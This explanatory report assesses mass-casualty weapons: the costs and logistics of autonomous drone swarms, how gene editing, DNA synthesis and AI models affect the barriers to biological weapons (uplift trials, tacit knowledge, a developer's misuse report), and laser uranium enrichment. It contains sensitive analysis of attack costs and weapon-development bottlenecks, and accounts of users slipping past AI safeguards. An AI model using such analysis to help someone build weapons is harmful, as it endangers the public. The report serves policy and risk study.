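A few weapons could already choose their own targets before this war. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, cite a 2017 survey that counted 49 deployed systems able to engage targets without an operator. The guns that protect ships from missiles are a familiar example. They also cite a 2021 UN report suggesting that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating fighters in Libya on its own. Such claims are hard to check because an autonomous strike can look like a piloted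 one. Kallenborn argues that treaty inspectors would also struggle to verify full autonomy, because it exists mainly in code.

Nobody is known to have fielded thousands of drones that search for people by themselves and coordinate with one another. Coordination may matter less for a massacre than for a battle, since independent drones could still kill many people even if several pursued the same victim. Choussat's weapon might therefore not be a swarm in Kallenborn's sense, but it would still need much more autonomy than a drone that a pilot flies almost to its target.

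### The cost of each death

Aguirre argues that small autonomous drones would be just as cost-effective as a nuclear strike on a major city, which might kill about 200,000 people, and far cheaper to develop. He supposes that near-future technology and mass production could bring the price of a drone down to $100. If half of the drones succeed, each death takes two, or $200. He doubles that to cover delivery, which gives $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

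Maas and colleagues compared the $40 million with the cost of nuclear weapons. An American B61 bomb costs about $4.9 million, and estimates for a North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. If one such warhead killed 200,000 people, it would cost between $90 and $265 per death, which is less than Aguirre's $400. Maas and colleagues conclude that drones might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so.

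Those prices exclude the cost of a nuclear programme, which runs to billions of dollars. A country that already has warheads gains little from a cheaper way to kill, but a country without them would have to pay for the whole programme first. If drones have a cost advantage, it is their low starting cost, which matters more than any other cost in determining how hard a weapon is to acquire.

The $100 price is the weakest number in the calculation. Choussat puts the price of a small attack drone today at about $500, plus about another $500 for a module that lets it home in on a target. The table uses these prices with Aguirre's method, including the doubling for delivery. The last two rows also apply Choussat's 75 percent failure rate for some types of drone.

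| Assumptions | Price per drone | Share that succeed | Cost per death | Cost of 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's | $100 | 50% | $400 | $40 million |
| Today's basic price | $500 | 50% | $2,000 | $200 million |
| Today's basic price and a high failure rate | $500 | 25% | $4,000 | $400 million |
| With the homing module | $1,000 | 25% | $8,000 | $800 million |

The $800 million in the last row is 20 times Aguirre's estimate. Many states could still afford that, but almost no terrorist group could. The failure rate may be too high for an attack on civilians, who have fewer defences than soldiers. But a drone that reaches its target does not always kill someone.

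Drone prices might fall further. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, a 2018 study by Turchin, estimated that a thousandfold increase in production would cut the cost of a drone about sevenfold, and suggested that the price could eventually approach one dollar. Mass production has since begun. President Putin said that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in a year, according to *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Yet small attack drones still cost hundreds of dollars. They are larger than the drones Turchin had in mind, but their price is a better guide to the cost of a working weapon than the price of a toy.

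Aguirre's calculation also leaves out several costs that would matter to an attacker:

- **Development and testing.** The price of a finished drone does not include the engineers, the failed designs or the trials.
- **Range.** The cheapest drones fly only a short way, and longer-range models cost several times as much.
- **People indoors.** The calculation assumes that the last victim is as easy to reach as the first. The first victims would be outside and unaware, but survivors would take shelter, so each further death would cost more.
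- **Discovery.** A plot that the police stop kills nobody. If only one plot in ten survived until the attack, the expected cost per death would rise tenfold, from $400 to $4,000 on Aguirre's own figures.

The last item is the most important for a terrorist group, because a state can start again after a failed programme but a small group whose members are in prison cannot.

### Logistics and secrecy

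In *Drones as Cheap WMD?* (2017), Aaron Mannes, who writes about terrorism on the blog TerrorWonk, raised practical objections to a scenario he had heard from a workshop speaker, in which a vast number of tiny autonomous drones devastated a city. His first objection was that sensors, processors and explosives all add weight, so the drone must either lose speed and range or become larger, and larger drones are harder to hide. The cheapest model he found cost $20 and flew for five minutes.

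Mannes's main objection was that the attackers would need workshops, storage, suppliers, somewhere to run thousands of tests, and then a network of supporters close to the target. Each extra person is another chance for a mistake, such as a traffic violation that leads the police to the plot. He concluded that a state could overcome many of these problems but would gain little from doing so, while terrorists would want the weapon but could not build it. He thought terrorists might be able to attack with a few hundred drones, though not easily, and that a group with good explosives would have simpler and more reliable options.

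Mannes wrote that the necessary technology did not exist in 2017, and drones can now do several things he doubted they could. But his points about secrecy do not depend on the state of AI, because a group with better software would still have to hide its warehouse and keep supporters from talking to the police.

One of Aguirre's online critics added that short-range drones could cover only a limited area from one starting point, and that their batteries would soon run down, so an attack might be over in minutes. The critic expected explosions and phone messages to raise the alarm quickly, and pointed out that most people are already inside a building or a vehicle at any given time. The critic also argued that an order for hundreds of thousands of killing machines is a major industrial project that no non-state group could complete.

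Aguirre replied that this assumed little improvement in the weapons and a willingness to protect every exposed place. But he agreed that for attacks with more than 1,000 casualties, smaller states were a far greater risk than terrorist groups. That is a large concession to the sceptics, because it means the main danger of attacks on this scale comes from governments, some of which could already get a weapon of mass destruction, rather than from people who cannot now get one.

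The argument about industrial scale has weakened for governments, because a shortage of factories no longer looks like an obstacle for a determined state. Maas and colleagues cited a 2019 forecast that the world's militaries would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Russia's figure of 1.5 million in a single year is 750 times as high, although the two numbers cover different kinds of aircraft, since the forecast came before armies began to buy cheap disposable drones in bulk.

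Most of the other objections would also not apply to a state that attacked people under its own control. It would not need secrecy, long range or a single overwhelming attack, and could kill over months. Kallenborn warns that such states might use swarms for genocide, because software could select victims by visible ethnic traits. Maas and colleagues list mass repression and genocide among the cases that need more research. The counter-argument is that genocidal governments have seldom lacked people willing to kill. Drones would increase the danger most where soldiers might refuse an order, and nobody knows how often that would happen.

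### The dispute over terrorist use

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a film warning of small autonomous drones, in which terrorists get hold of them and carry out mass killings. Paul Scharre, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, called the film "very much science fiction" in IEEE Spectrum (2017). After the film's supporters answered him point by point, he wrote in IEEE Spectrum (2018) that the two sides could agree on what was technically feasible and still disagree about what would happen. The dispute was as much about politics and how institutions react to new technology as about engineering.

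Few of the readers who replied to Choussat in 2026 denied that the drones could exist. Several said that a terrorist who wants to kill strangers has simpler and cheaper methods, and past attacks support them. The attackers in Christchurch and Orlando each killed about 50 people with guns. Others doubted that any current group has even the technical skill of Aum Shinrikyo, and expected intelligence services to notice a complicated plot.

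In his answers, Choussat accepted much of this. He agreed that terrorists would not be the first to have such weapons, and that a group might find them harder to obtain and use than a truck. He thinks governments will want them first, partly as a deterrent. He argues that terrorists could use them later, because he expects costs to collapse once large armies mass-produce autonomous drones, and the weapons to spread through smuggling or through states that arm their allies. His example is the Shahed, a long-range attack drone that Iran developed and the Houthis in Yemen now use.

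Such transfers do happen. Russell notes that, according to the UN, Kargu drones reached non-state forces and were used in Libya in 2020 despite an arms embargo. But the groups in these examples resemble small armies. The Houthis, like many other non-state forces with advanced drones, control territory and have a government's support. A hidden cell in a distant city has neither, and it could not easily store or prepare a large shipment even if it received one.

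Choussat's argument about transfer is therefore convincing for militias with state sponsors but much weaker for small terrorist groups. Most terrorists would not choose drones because simpler methods are available, but that objection does not apply to a group that wants to kill 10,000 people. No simple method, such as a shooting, can kill that many, so the group might look at drones, pathogens or chemicals.

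### Compared with a nuclear strike and a pandemic

Maas and colleagues quote Kallenborn's view that swarms could match the destruction at Hiroshima and Nagasaki but are unlikely to match most larger nuclear weapons. If he is right, an attack on one city could plausibly kill up to around 100,000 people. Nobody has tested this, and the objections about shelter and range suggest that most attackers would kill fewer.

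Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions, far below the 10 percent of humanity that other writers use. They still judge drone swarms unlikely to reach that threshold in the near future. Their industrial reasons have weakened since they wrote, but they also point out that states wanting to kill on that scale already have nuclear weapons. They report that the US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the targeted countries alone.

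Turchin considered the most extreme question, whether drones could kill everyone. He set four conditions for drones to become a global catastrophic risk:

1. Progress towards human-level general AI is slow compared with progress in narrower AI and manufacturing.
2. Drones become extremely cheap, perhaps under one dollar each.
3. Defences fall behind.
4. Great powers build swarms as strategic weapons for use against civilians.

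He put the chance that drones alone would cause human extinction at about 1 percent. He gave no time period and did not calculate the number, so it is best read as meaning that extinction is possible but unlikely. He thought drones were more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

Some of Turchin's conditions seem further from being met than they did in 2018. He thought manufacturers might be able to produce tens of billions of small military drones during the 2020s. Russia, one of the largest producers, has reported producing 1.5 million drones in a year. General AI has also advanced quickly, which makes his first condition harder to meet, although faster progress in AI may create other dangers.

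The harm drones can do is limited because it grows, at best, in proportion to the number an attacker builds. An attacker who wants to kill ten times as many people needs at least ten times as many drones, and probably more, since the remaining people will be harder to reach. Each nuclear weapon can also be used only once, but a single one can kill more than 100,000 people, so a few hundred are enough for a catastrophe.

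A contagious disease can keep spreading without further effort from the attacker. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to about 1,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but the 1918 influenza pandemic still killed tens of millions. Diseases that do not pass easily between people, such as anthrax, do not spread this way. The harm from an anthrax attack depends on how much the attacker releases, much as the harm from drones depends on how many the attacker launches.

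| Event | What limits the harm | Rough scale of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attack on a city | The number of drones that reach people | Up to about 100,000, untested |
| One nuclear bomb on a city | The size of the bomb and the density of the population | Tens to hundreds of thousands |
| Large nuclear war | The number of weapons and the effects on climate and food | Hundreds of millions or more |
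| Severe pandemic | Contagiousness, lethality and the public response | Millions to hundreds of millions |

Turchin similarly wrote that killing everyone with biological weapons might cost thousands of times less than doing so with drones, though biological weapons are harder to control. He also wrote that advances in laser isotope separation could make nuclear bombs much cheaper. He offered little evidence for either claim, and even if a weapon is cheap, people without the necessary skill may be unable to make it.

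## How much easier have gene editing and related advances made biological weapons?

Building and altering DNA has become much cheaper and easier since the early 2000s, and AI models now give beginners advice that once came only from specialists. It is far less certain how much easier these advances have made it to produce a working biological weapon. In the largest published laboratory trial, AI models from mid-2025 helped beginners with some of the steps but did not make them more likely to finish the whole task. Newer models are considerably more capable, but researchers have tested them mostly on written plans.

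### What each technology changes

Around 2000, reading DNA was slow and expensive, synthesizing it was at an early stage, and editing it was very difficult. All three are now "commonplace, inexpensive, and ubiquitous across the world", according to the book chapter *Biosecurity, Biosafety, and Dual Use*. They would not all help a weapon-maker in the same way.

Gene editing makes it quicker and cheaper to make a chosen change to an organism, but the user still has to obtain the organism, know which change to make and find out whether it worked. After Clapper's warning about genome editing in 2016, the Genetic Literacy Project's *Can CRISPR make cheap, GM-based WMDs?* argued that enhancing a pathogen would require deep knowledge of its genetics. A government might have scientists with that knowledge, but most terrorist groups would not. Piers Millett, a bioweapons specialist quoted in the article,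 thought a weapon-maker would have to master a "wide raft of technologies", of which CRISPR is only one.

DNA synthesis mainly affects the materials barrier. Governments have long tried to restrict access to dangerous pathogens by controlling who may hold samples. Synthesis could in principle let someone start from a genetic sequence instead, which people can copy and send as information. But turning DNA into a living, infectious organism takes a laboratory and considerable skill, and many DNA suppliers check what their customers order.

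Two main kinds of AI affect the knowledge barrier. Chatbots built on large language models can explain the scientific literature, help to plan experiments and suggest why one failed. Biological design tools are more specialised. They are trained on data such as protein structures and propose new molecules or sequences. Neither kind supplies materials, equipment or hands-on skill. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that someone must physically make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it is useful.

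| Technology | What it makes easier | What it leaves to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Gene editing | Changing an organism the user already has | Obtaining the organism, knowing what to change, testing, production, delivery |
| DNA synthesis | Obtaining genetic material without a natural sample | Turning DNA into a working organism, testing, production, delivery |
| AI chatbots | Finding and applying expert knowledge | Materials, equipment, manual skill, production, delivery |
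| AI design tools | Proposing new molecules and sequences | Making them and finding out whether they work |

None of these technologies removes the need for secrecy, though a smaller project with fewer people would be easier to hide.

### Why attention has moved away from gene editing

In 2016 CRISPR was the newest tool and attracted most of the warnings. Many specialists now worry more about synthesis and AI, because these could help the many people who lack a pathogen or the training to work with it. Gene editing gives the most help to the much smaller group who have both, and who could already alter organisms before CRISPR.

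The newer technologies also reinforce one another. A design tool is of little use to someone who cannot get the DNA made, and even someone who can get it cheaply must know what to do with it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described recent progress in editing and synthesis as "turbocharged by AI", and warned that machine learning was making previously specialised knowledge more accessible.

Recent policy reflects this change of emphasis. Earlier in 2026, a group of scientists, AI companies and biotechnology firms asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders, and in November the White House issued a national screening policy, as the Congressional Research Service reports. Screening appeals to policymakers partly because someone must physically make a computer design before it can harm anyone.

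Gene editing removes few of the obstacles for a small group starting from nothing. It could still help a well-equipped state programme, which could use it together with synthesis and AI. It would be hard to say afterwards how much each had contributed.

### The case that the barrier has fallen

People who think the barrier has fallen rely mainly on evidence of the technical knowledge AI models can supply. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work, even though each expert answered questions in their own specialty. This matters because beginners usually need an experienced colleague to help them troubleshoot.

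AI developers have also become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is an assessment by a large international panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its press release, carried in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), noted that several companies added stronger safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help does not show that the models provide it, but the safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate users, so the companies had some reason not to exaggerate the danger.

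Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later went further in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company wrote that tests had clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it could no longer give that assurance for its current models.

The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) makes the argument most strongly. It cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds wrote much better plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they had a leading AI model, and it notes how quickly successive models had improved. AI models supply knowledge, and George Mason University (2024), describing the work of its political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, identifies the necessary knowledge as the most significant barrier to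 biological weapons.

AI design tools have advanced too. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, concluded that AI helped most with the early stages of research, such as forming ideas and designing experiments. Existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins. They could also model, with serious limitations, some of the features that make a pathogen more harmful. No tool could design a virus from scratch, and the committee thought suitable training data for that did not exist.

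That last limit, which an expert committee described in 2025, has turned out to be less firm than it looked. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience described bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) whose genomes an AI model had designed. They worked in the laboratory, some better than the best natural ones, and the most unusual differed by 7 percent from anything known in nature. Bacteriophages have very small genomes and do not infect people, so the result does not show that AI can design a human pathogen.

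AI may also start to take over some of the practical work. AI agents, which carry out many tasks in a row without supervision, are beginning to connect to laboratory equipment and robots, according to the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the companies that build the most advanced models, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) that agents combined with biological tools might have abilities that testing either alone would not reveal. The National Academies expected automated laboratories to eventually ease the bottleneck between design and physical production. Access to such laboratories would then become a barrier, which their owners could control.

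### Trials on paper and on computers

An uplift trial compares people who have AI help with similar people who do not. In the cheapest kind, participants write a plan or answer questions. Anthropic tested 30 experts in 2024 and found no significant benefit from its Claude 3 model. In 2025 it compared plans for acquiring a biological weapon. A table of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The two trials differed in design, so comparing their results gives only rough evidence of progress.

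The most detailed computer-based study is *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments to work on eight sets of biology problems, some with several AI models and some with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores.

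The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question while the novices had ample time, so the comparison between them is less impressive than it sounds. The AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models and might have done better with practice. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study is good evidence that AI can supply expert knowledge to novices, but no participant had to carry out an experiment.

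Tests of whether AI improves written attack plans have had mixed results. RAND, an American research organisation, found in a 2024 exercise that access to the AI models of the time did not significantly change the plans' quality. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-Enabled Biological Threats* reviewed such exercises and concluded that AI might not transform the risk but could still weaken older barriers. Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates averaged 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone in a 2026 test, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

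Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one of the newest trials, a small planning exercise comparing novices using the AI company's Beam model with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The comparison suits a company deciding whether its release would add to existing dangers, but it does not show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. The exercise covered a single pathogen, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection is also in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

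### Trials in the laboratory

Laboratory trials are much rarer. In 2025 Anthropic ran one with eight people and found no evidence that AI helped. In another, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, five of ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory were given AI. The AI group did somewhat better, but the trial was too small to show whether AI was the reason.

A much larger trial followed in the summer of 2025, run by Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 had only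 the internet. Everyone had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, with no teacher, to attempt tasks that represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to find out for themselves which methods and supplies to use.

Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes were too few for the trial to measure AI's effect precisely. The 95 percent confidence interval for that effect ranges from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

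The intermediate results favoured the AI group, which was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On the core task that most people managed, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

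The models were least useful when a task depended on exact details, which they often got wrong. People using them ordered supplies sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to see it as less helpful, while people without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

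The result surprised most of the people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a good record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish, about five times the actual figure. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40 percent.

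The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did a trillion dollars of damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent after they learned the result. If a future trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median would be 0.7 percent. A fivefold improvement in the laboratory would therefore only roughly double their original estimate of the risk. These numbers are educated guesses, and the middle half of the forecasts in the first survey ranged from 0.005 percent to 1 percent.

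| Trial | People | Task | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 | Laboratory work | Not stated | No evidence of uplift |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 | Laboratory work | Internet only | Favoured AI, but too small to judge |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 57 | Problems on a computer | Internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | Laboratory work | Internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
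| Reflection, 2026 | A small number | Written plan | Another AI model | Not statistically significant |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, recommends against comparing these results directly, because answering questions, planning an experiment and carrying it out are different skills. Even so, AI has produced its largest measured gains on written tasks and much smaller ones in laboratory work.

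### The argument from tacit knowledge

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would let the unskilled make biological weapons. They said this about synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and CRISPR, and now about AI. She thinks they overrate written information and underrate tacit knowledge.

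Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union. Scientists at a Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff there could not produce it until some of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the factory took three more years, for a total of five, and the final product differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site. The staff in both cases were professionals with state money and official instructions, so a group with only the instructions would probably do worse.

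Ben Ouagrham-Gormley divides tacit knowledge into several kinds. Some belongs to individuals, who may not know that one of their habits is essential to the result. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organisation arranges its work. A secret programme has particular trouble building up any of these, because keeping people apart to avoid discovery stops them learning from one another.

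Abi Olvera, a writer at the Golden Gate Institute for AI, writes in *Tacit Knowledge* that delicate laboratory procedures rely on muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire through hands-on training and cannot get by reading. Kathleen Vogel argued in the book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that American analysts paid too much attention to materials and published science and too little to the social conditions in which laboratory work succeeds or fails.

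Many forecasts also leave out the later stages of making a weapon, according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Once somebody has a pathogen in a laboratory, they still have to produce enough of it, keep it stable, test it and find a way to spread it, and each stage needs different skills. American and Soviet scientists sometimes failed because of contamination. Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and scientists, failed partly at these later stages.

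History supports much of this, though it does not show that the barrier is permanent. The Stepnogorsk factory did eventually make its weapon. A state can accept a five-year delay, but a small group hiding from the police may not have that long. The Soviet programme also aimed to make weapons on an industrial scale, which is harder than making enough for one attack, and its scientists worked long before laboratories could buy standard kits or order DNA.

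### Whether AI coaching answers it

An AI model that can look at a photograph of a failed experiment and suggest what went wrong offers some of the help a mentor would, which a manual can't. Moulange speaks of the end of the tacit-knowledge barrier. In a 2025 paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that safety tests had relied too heavily on that barrier. They pointed to people without formal training who had completed difficult technical projects, including the Norwegian terrorist who built a large bomb in 2011. They also argued that people can put much supposedly tacit knowledge into words.

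Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that a beginner cannot tell good AI advice from bad, and that even perfect instructions do not give anyone the skill to follow them or adapt them to local conditions. AI may help experts diagnose problems, but the experts still have to test the solution. She also believes that new tools tend to require new expertise.

The Active Site trial partly supports both sides. Novices could not recognise the models' mistakes, and having a great deal of expert knowledge on a screen did not raise the number who finished, which supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view. But five people finished the core tasks with no AI and no teacher, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim that laboratory skill passes only from person to person. Some people can evidently learn a fair amount from videos, practice and repeated failure.

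However, the trial tested only part of the knowledge barrier and removed most other barriers. The participants worked in a laboratory that someone else had paid for and stocked, could try as often as they liked, had nothing to hide and did not have to produce or deliver a weapon.

The age of the models also matters. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI and employs one of the study's senior authors, noted in a commentary that companies released four new leading models during the trial. The participants may also have used the models poorly, since about 40 percent never uploaded an image. A more practised user with a current model might get much more help. The forecasters expected only slow progress. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of AI users would finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. But AI has often improved faster on written tests than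 forecasters expected, and there is no strong reason to trust their forecasts more here.

Because small gains are possible at many stages, the later stages are especially important. Suppose a project has six stages and a group has a 50 percent chance of completing each.

| Invented example | Chance of completing all six stages |
|---|---|
| 50% at every stage | 1.6% |
| 70% at one stage, 50% at the others | 2.2% |
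| 70% at every stage | 12% |

Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold improvement for a typical task, which would raise a 50 percent chance of success to 70 percent. An improvement of that size makes little difference at one stage, which is why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to studies of a single stage. If it occurred at every stage, it would make overall success more than seven times as likely. In the trial, however, the small gains on separate tasks did not lead more participants to finish. None of the trials shows whether AI helps with the later stages.

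Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. A trained biologist already has much of the tacit knowledge and can spot bad advice, so AI might fill some of the gaps in that person's expertise. METR wants researchers to start designing trials with expert teams, but expects these to be much harder because experts are difficult to recruit and success in new research is difficult to define. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.

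*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* makes the same distinction between users. Lone actors gain mostly information and remain limited by their skills. Organised groups can combine that information with the skills and equipment of several people. States may gain proportionally the least because they can already do so much, but a modest improvement by a state could matter more.

### What Anthropic found on its own platform

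Anthropic's September 2026 report is some of the first public evidence of what people have tried to do with AI, as opposed to what trials suggest they could do. It describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development, all by users in places where the company does not offer its service. Anthropic calls the users "working scientists" and does not assert that they intended harm.

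In the first case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military institute carry out research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator of the service the researchers used was back within days, and Claude later helped edit some of the project's written results. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters restricted this person to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help with data and study design.

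A third user had one of the company's newest models draft a complete grant application on a different group of viruses in about an hour. The last two cases involved toxins, and the filters let most of that work through. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the toxin research could equally have led to medicines.

The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* described the cases as potential plots but also reported that the company could not tell whether their purpose was legitimate. The evidence better supports the more cautious reading. Anthropic reviewed a month of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that the cases did not show an imminent biological threat arising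 from Claude's help.

The report gives little evidence about terrorists, because the users were trained scientists with institutional support, and some appeared to have access to the viruses they were studying. It also does not measure how much Claude helped them, since nobody knows how the same scientists would have managed without it. The report is useful because it shows that scientists at state-linked institutions want the best models enough to get around the company's restrictions. Such scientists can make good use of AI's advice, and the published laboratory trials have left them out.

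### Why the worst case is so severe

Biological weapons vary enormously in how much harm they could do. The National Academies expected an attack with an AI-designed toxin to remain local, but thought a contagious agent could cause an epidemic or a pandemic.

A low success rate is less reassuring for pandemic pathogens than for drones. If 95 percent of attempts to build drones failed, the attacker would have far fewer drones and would kill far fewer people, but with the same failure rate for pandemic pathogens, a single success could still be a global disaster. Small changes in the number of people capable of making a weapon therefore matter more for contagious agents than for other weapons, even though most of those people would never want to use one.

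It also weakens part of the argument from tacit knowledge. The difficulty of mass production protects us best against weapons that do not spread, because the attacker has to make enough to reach every victim. If the agent spread by infection, the attacker could make less but would still have to produce some of it. Smallpox is contagious, but the Soviet factory could not produce its smallpox weapon without the designers. Making a pathogen that spreads well among people is also hard. In 2025 the National Academies found that AI tools could not accurately predict how transmissible an agent would be.

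The most extreme case scientists have discussed is mirror life, which does not exist. Many of the molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once hoped to create such a bacterium, warned in the journal *Science* that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise it, and that it could spread widely and cause a catastrophe. They thought creating one was at least a decade away and asked that nobody do so unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. Building one would take a large, highly skilled effort, so for now mirror life affects estimates of how bad the worst case could be more than estimates of how many people could cause it.

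## Does laser enrichment make nuclear weapons easier to obtain?

Laser enrichment could help a technically advanced state produce bomb material in secret, but it would do very little for a terrorist group. There is no public evidence that any state has built a bomb this way, and nobody yet runs a commercial laser plant. On 30 November 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a plant in Kentucky that could become the first. The plant would give the United States a source of reactor fuel, but critics worry that other countries might copy it.

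### Why the material is the main barrier

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. States have used highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Plutonium forms inside reactors and takes a separate chemical plant to extract. Neither material can be mined ready for use, and making either requires a great deal of industry. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, spent more than 80 percent of its budget on producing fissile material and only about 4 percent on the laboratory that designed the weapons.

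Much of the physics has since become public. VCDNP (2025), the Vienna research centre that published Zarka's paper, thinks a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state actor, but that such a group might be able to build a crude device using information already available. The main obstacle would be getting the fissile material, which governments mostly keep behind armed guards and fortified barriers.

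States can make their own fissile material, but until now they have needed large plants that other governments had some chance of noticing. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, attribute much of the success in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons to the difficulty of getting fissile material and the visibility of nuclear plants. Only nine states have nuclear weapons. A technology that made enrichment plants cheap and hard to see would weaken both protections.

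Raizen and Slakey explain in *The Benefits and Risks of Laser Isotope Separation* that enrichment can produce either reactor fuel or weapons material. Centrifuges separate uranium isotopes by mass, while lasers separate them by their response to light. Either kind of plant could in principle produce both materials, though neither helps a state that chooses to make its weapons from plutonium.

### The dispute over the first licence

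In 2009 Global Laser Enrichment, a company then led by General Electric and Hitachi, applied to build a plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, that would use SILEX, the Australian laser process. The same year, the physicist James Acton, of the Carnegie Endowment, argued that regulators should be willing to refuse such a technology. In a passage reproduced on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009), he wrote that enrichment accounts for less than 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so making it cheaper would save consumers little. He also thought a small secret laser plant would probably be even harder to find than a secret centrifuge plant of similar capacity.

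Other critics worried about the example the plant would set. Common Dreams (2009) published a letter to the NRC whose signatories warned of a "demonstration effect", arguing that other states would want laser enrichment if the United States treated it as commercially viable.

In *Nature* in 2010, the physicist Francis Slakey and the economist Linda Cohen warned that enrichment plants were becoming so small and cheap that satellites would hardly be able to detect them, and urged Congress to discourage the technology. They estimated that laser enrichment would save an American household no more than about $2 a month, according to UC Irvine's *Laser-based uranium enrichment risky*. After the article appeared, the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, met them and said publicly that the agency might need to re-examine some aspects of the plant.

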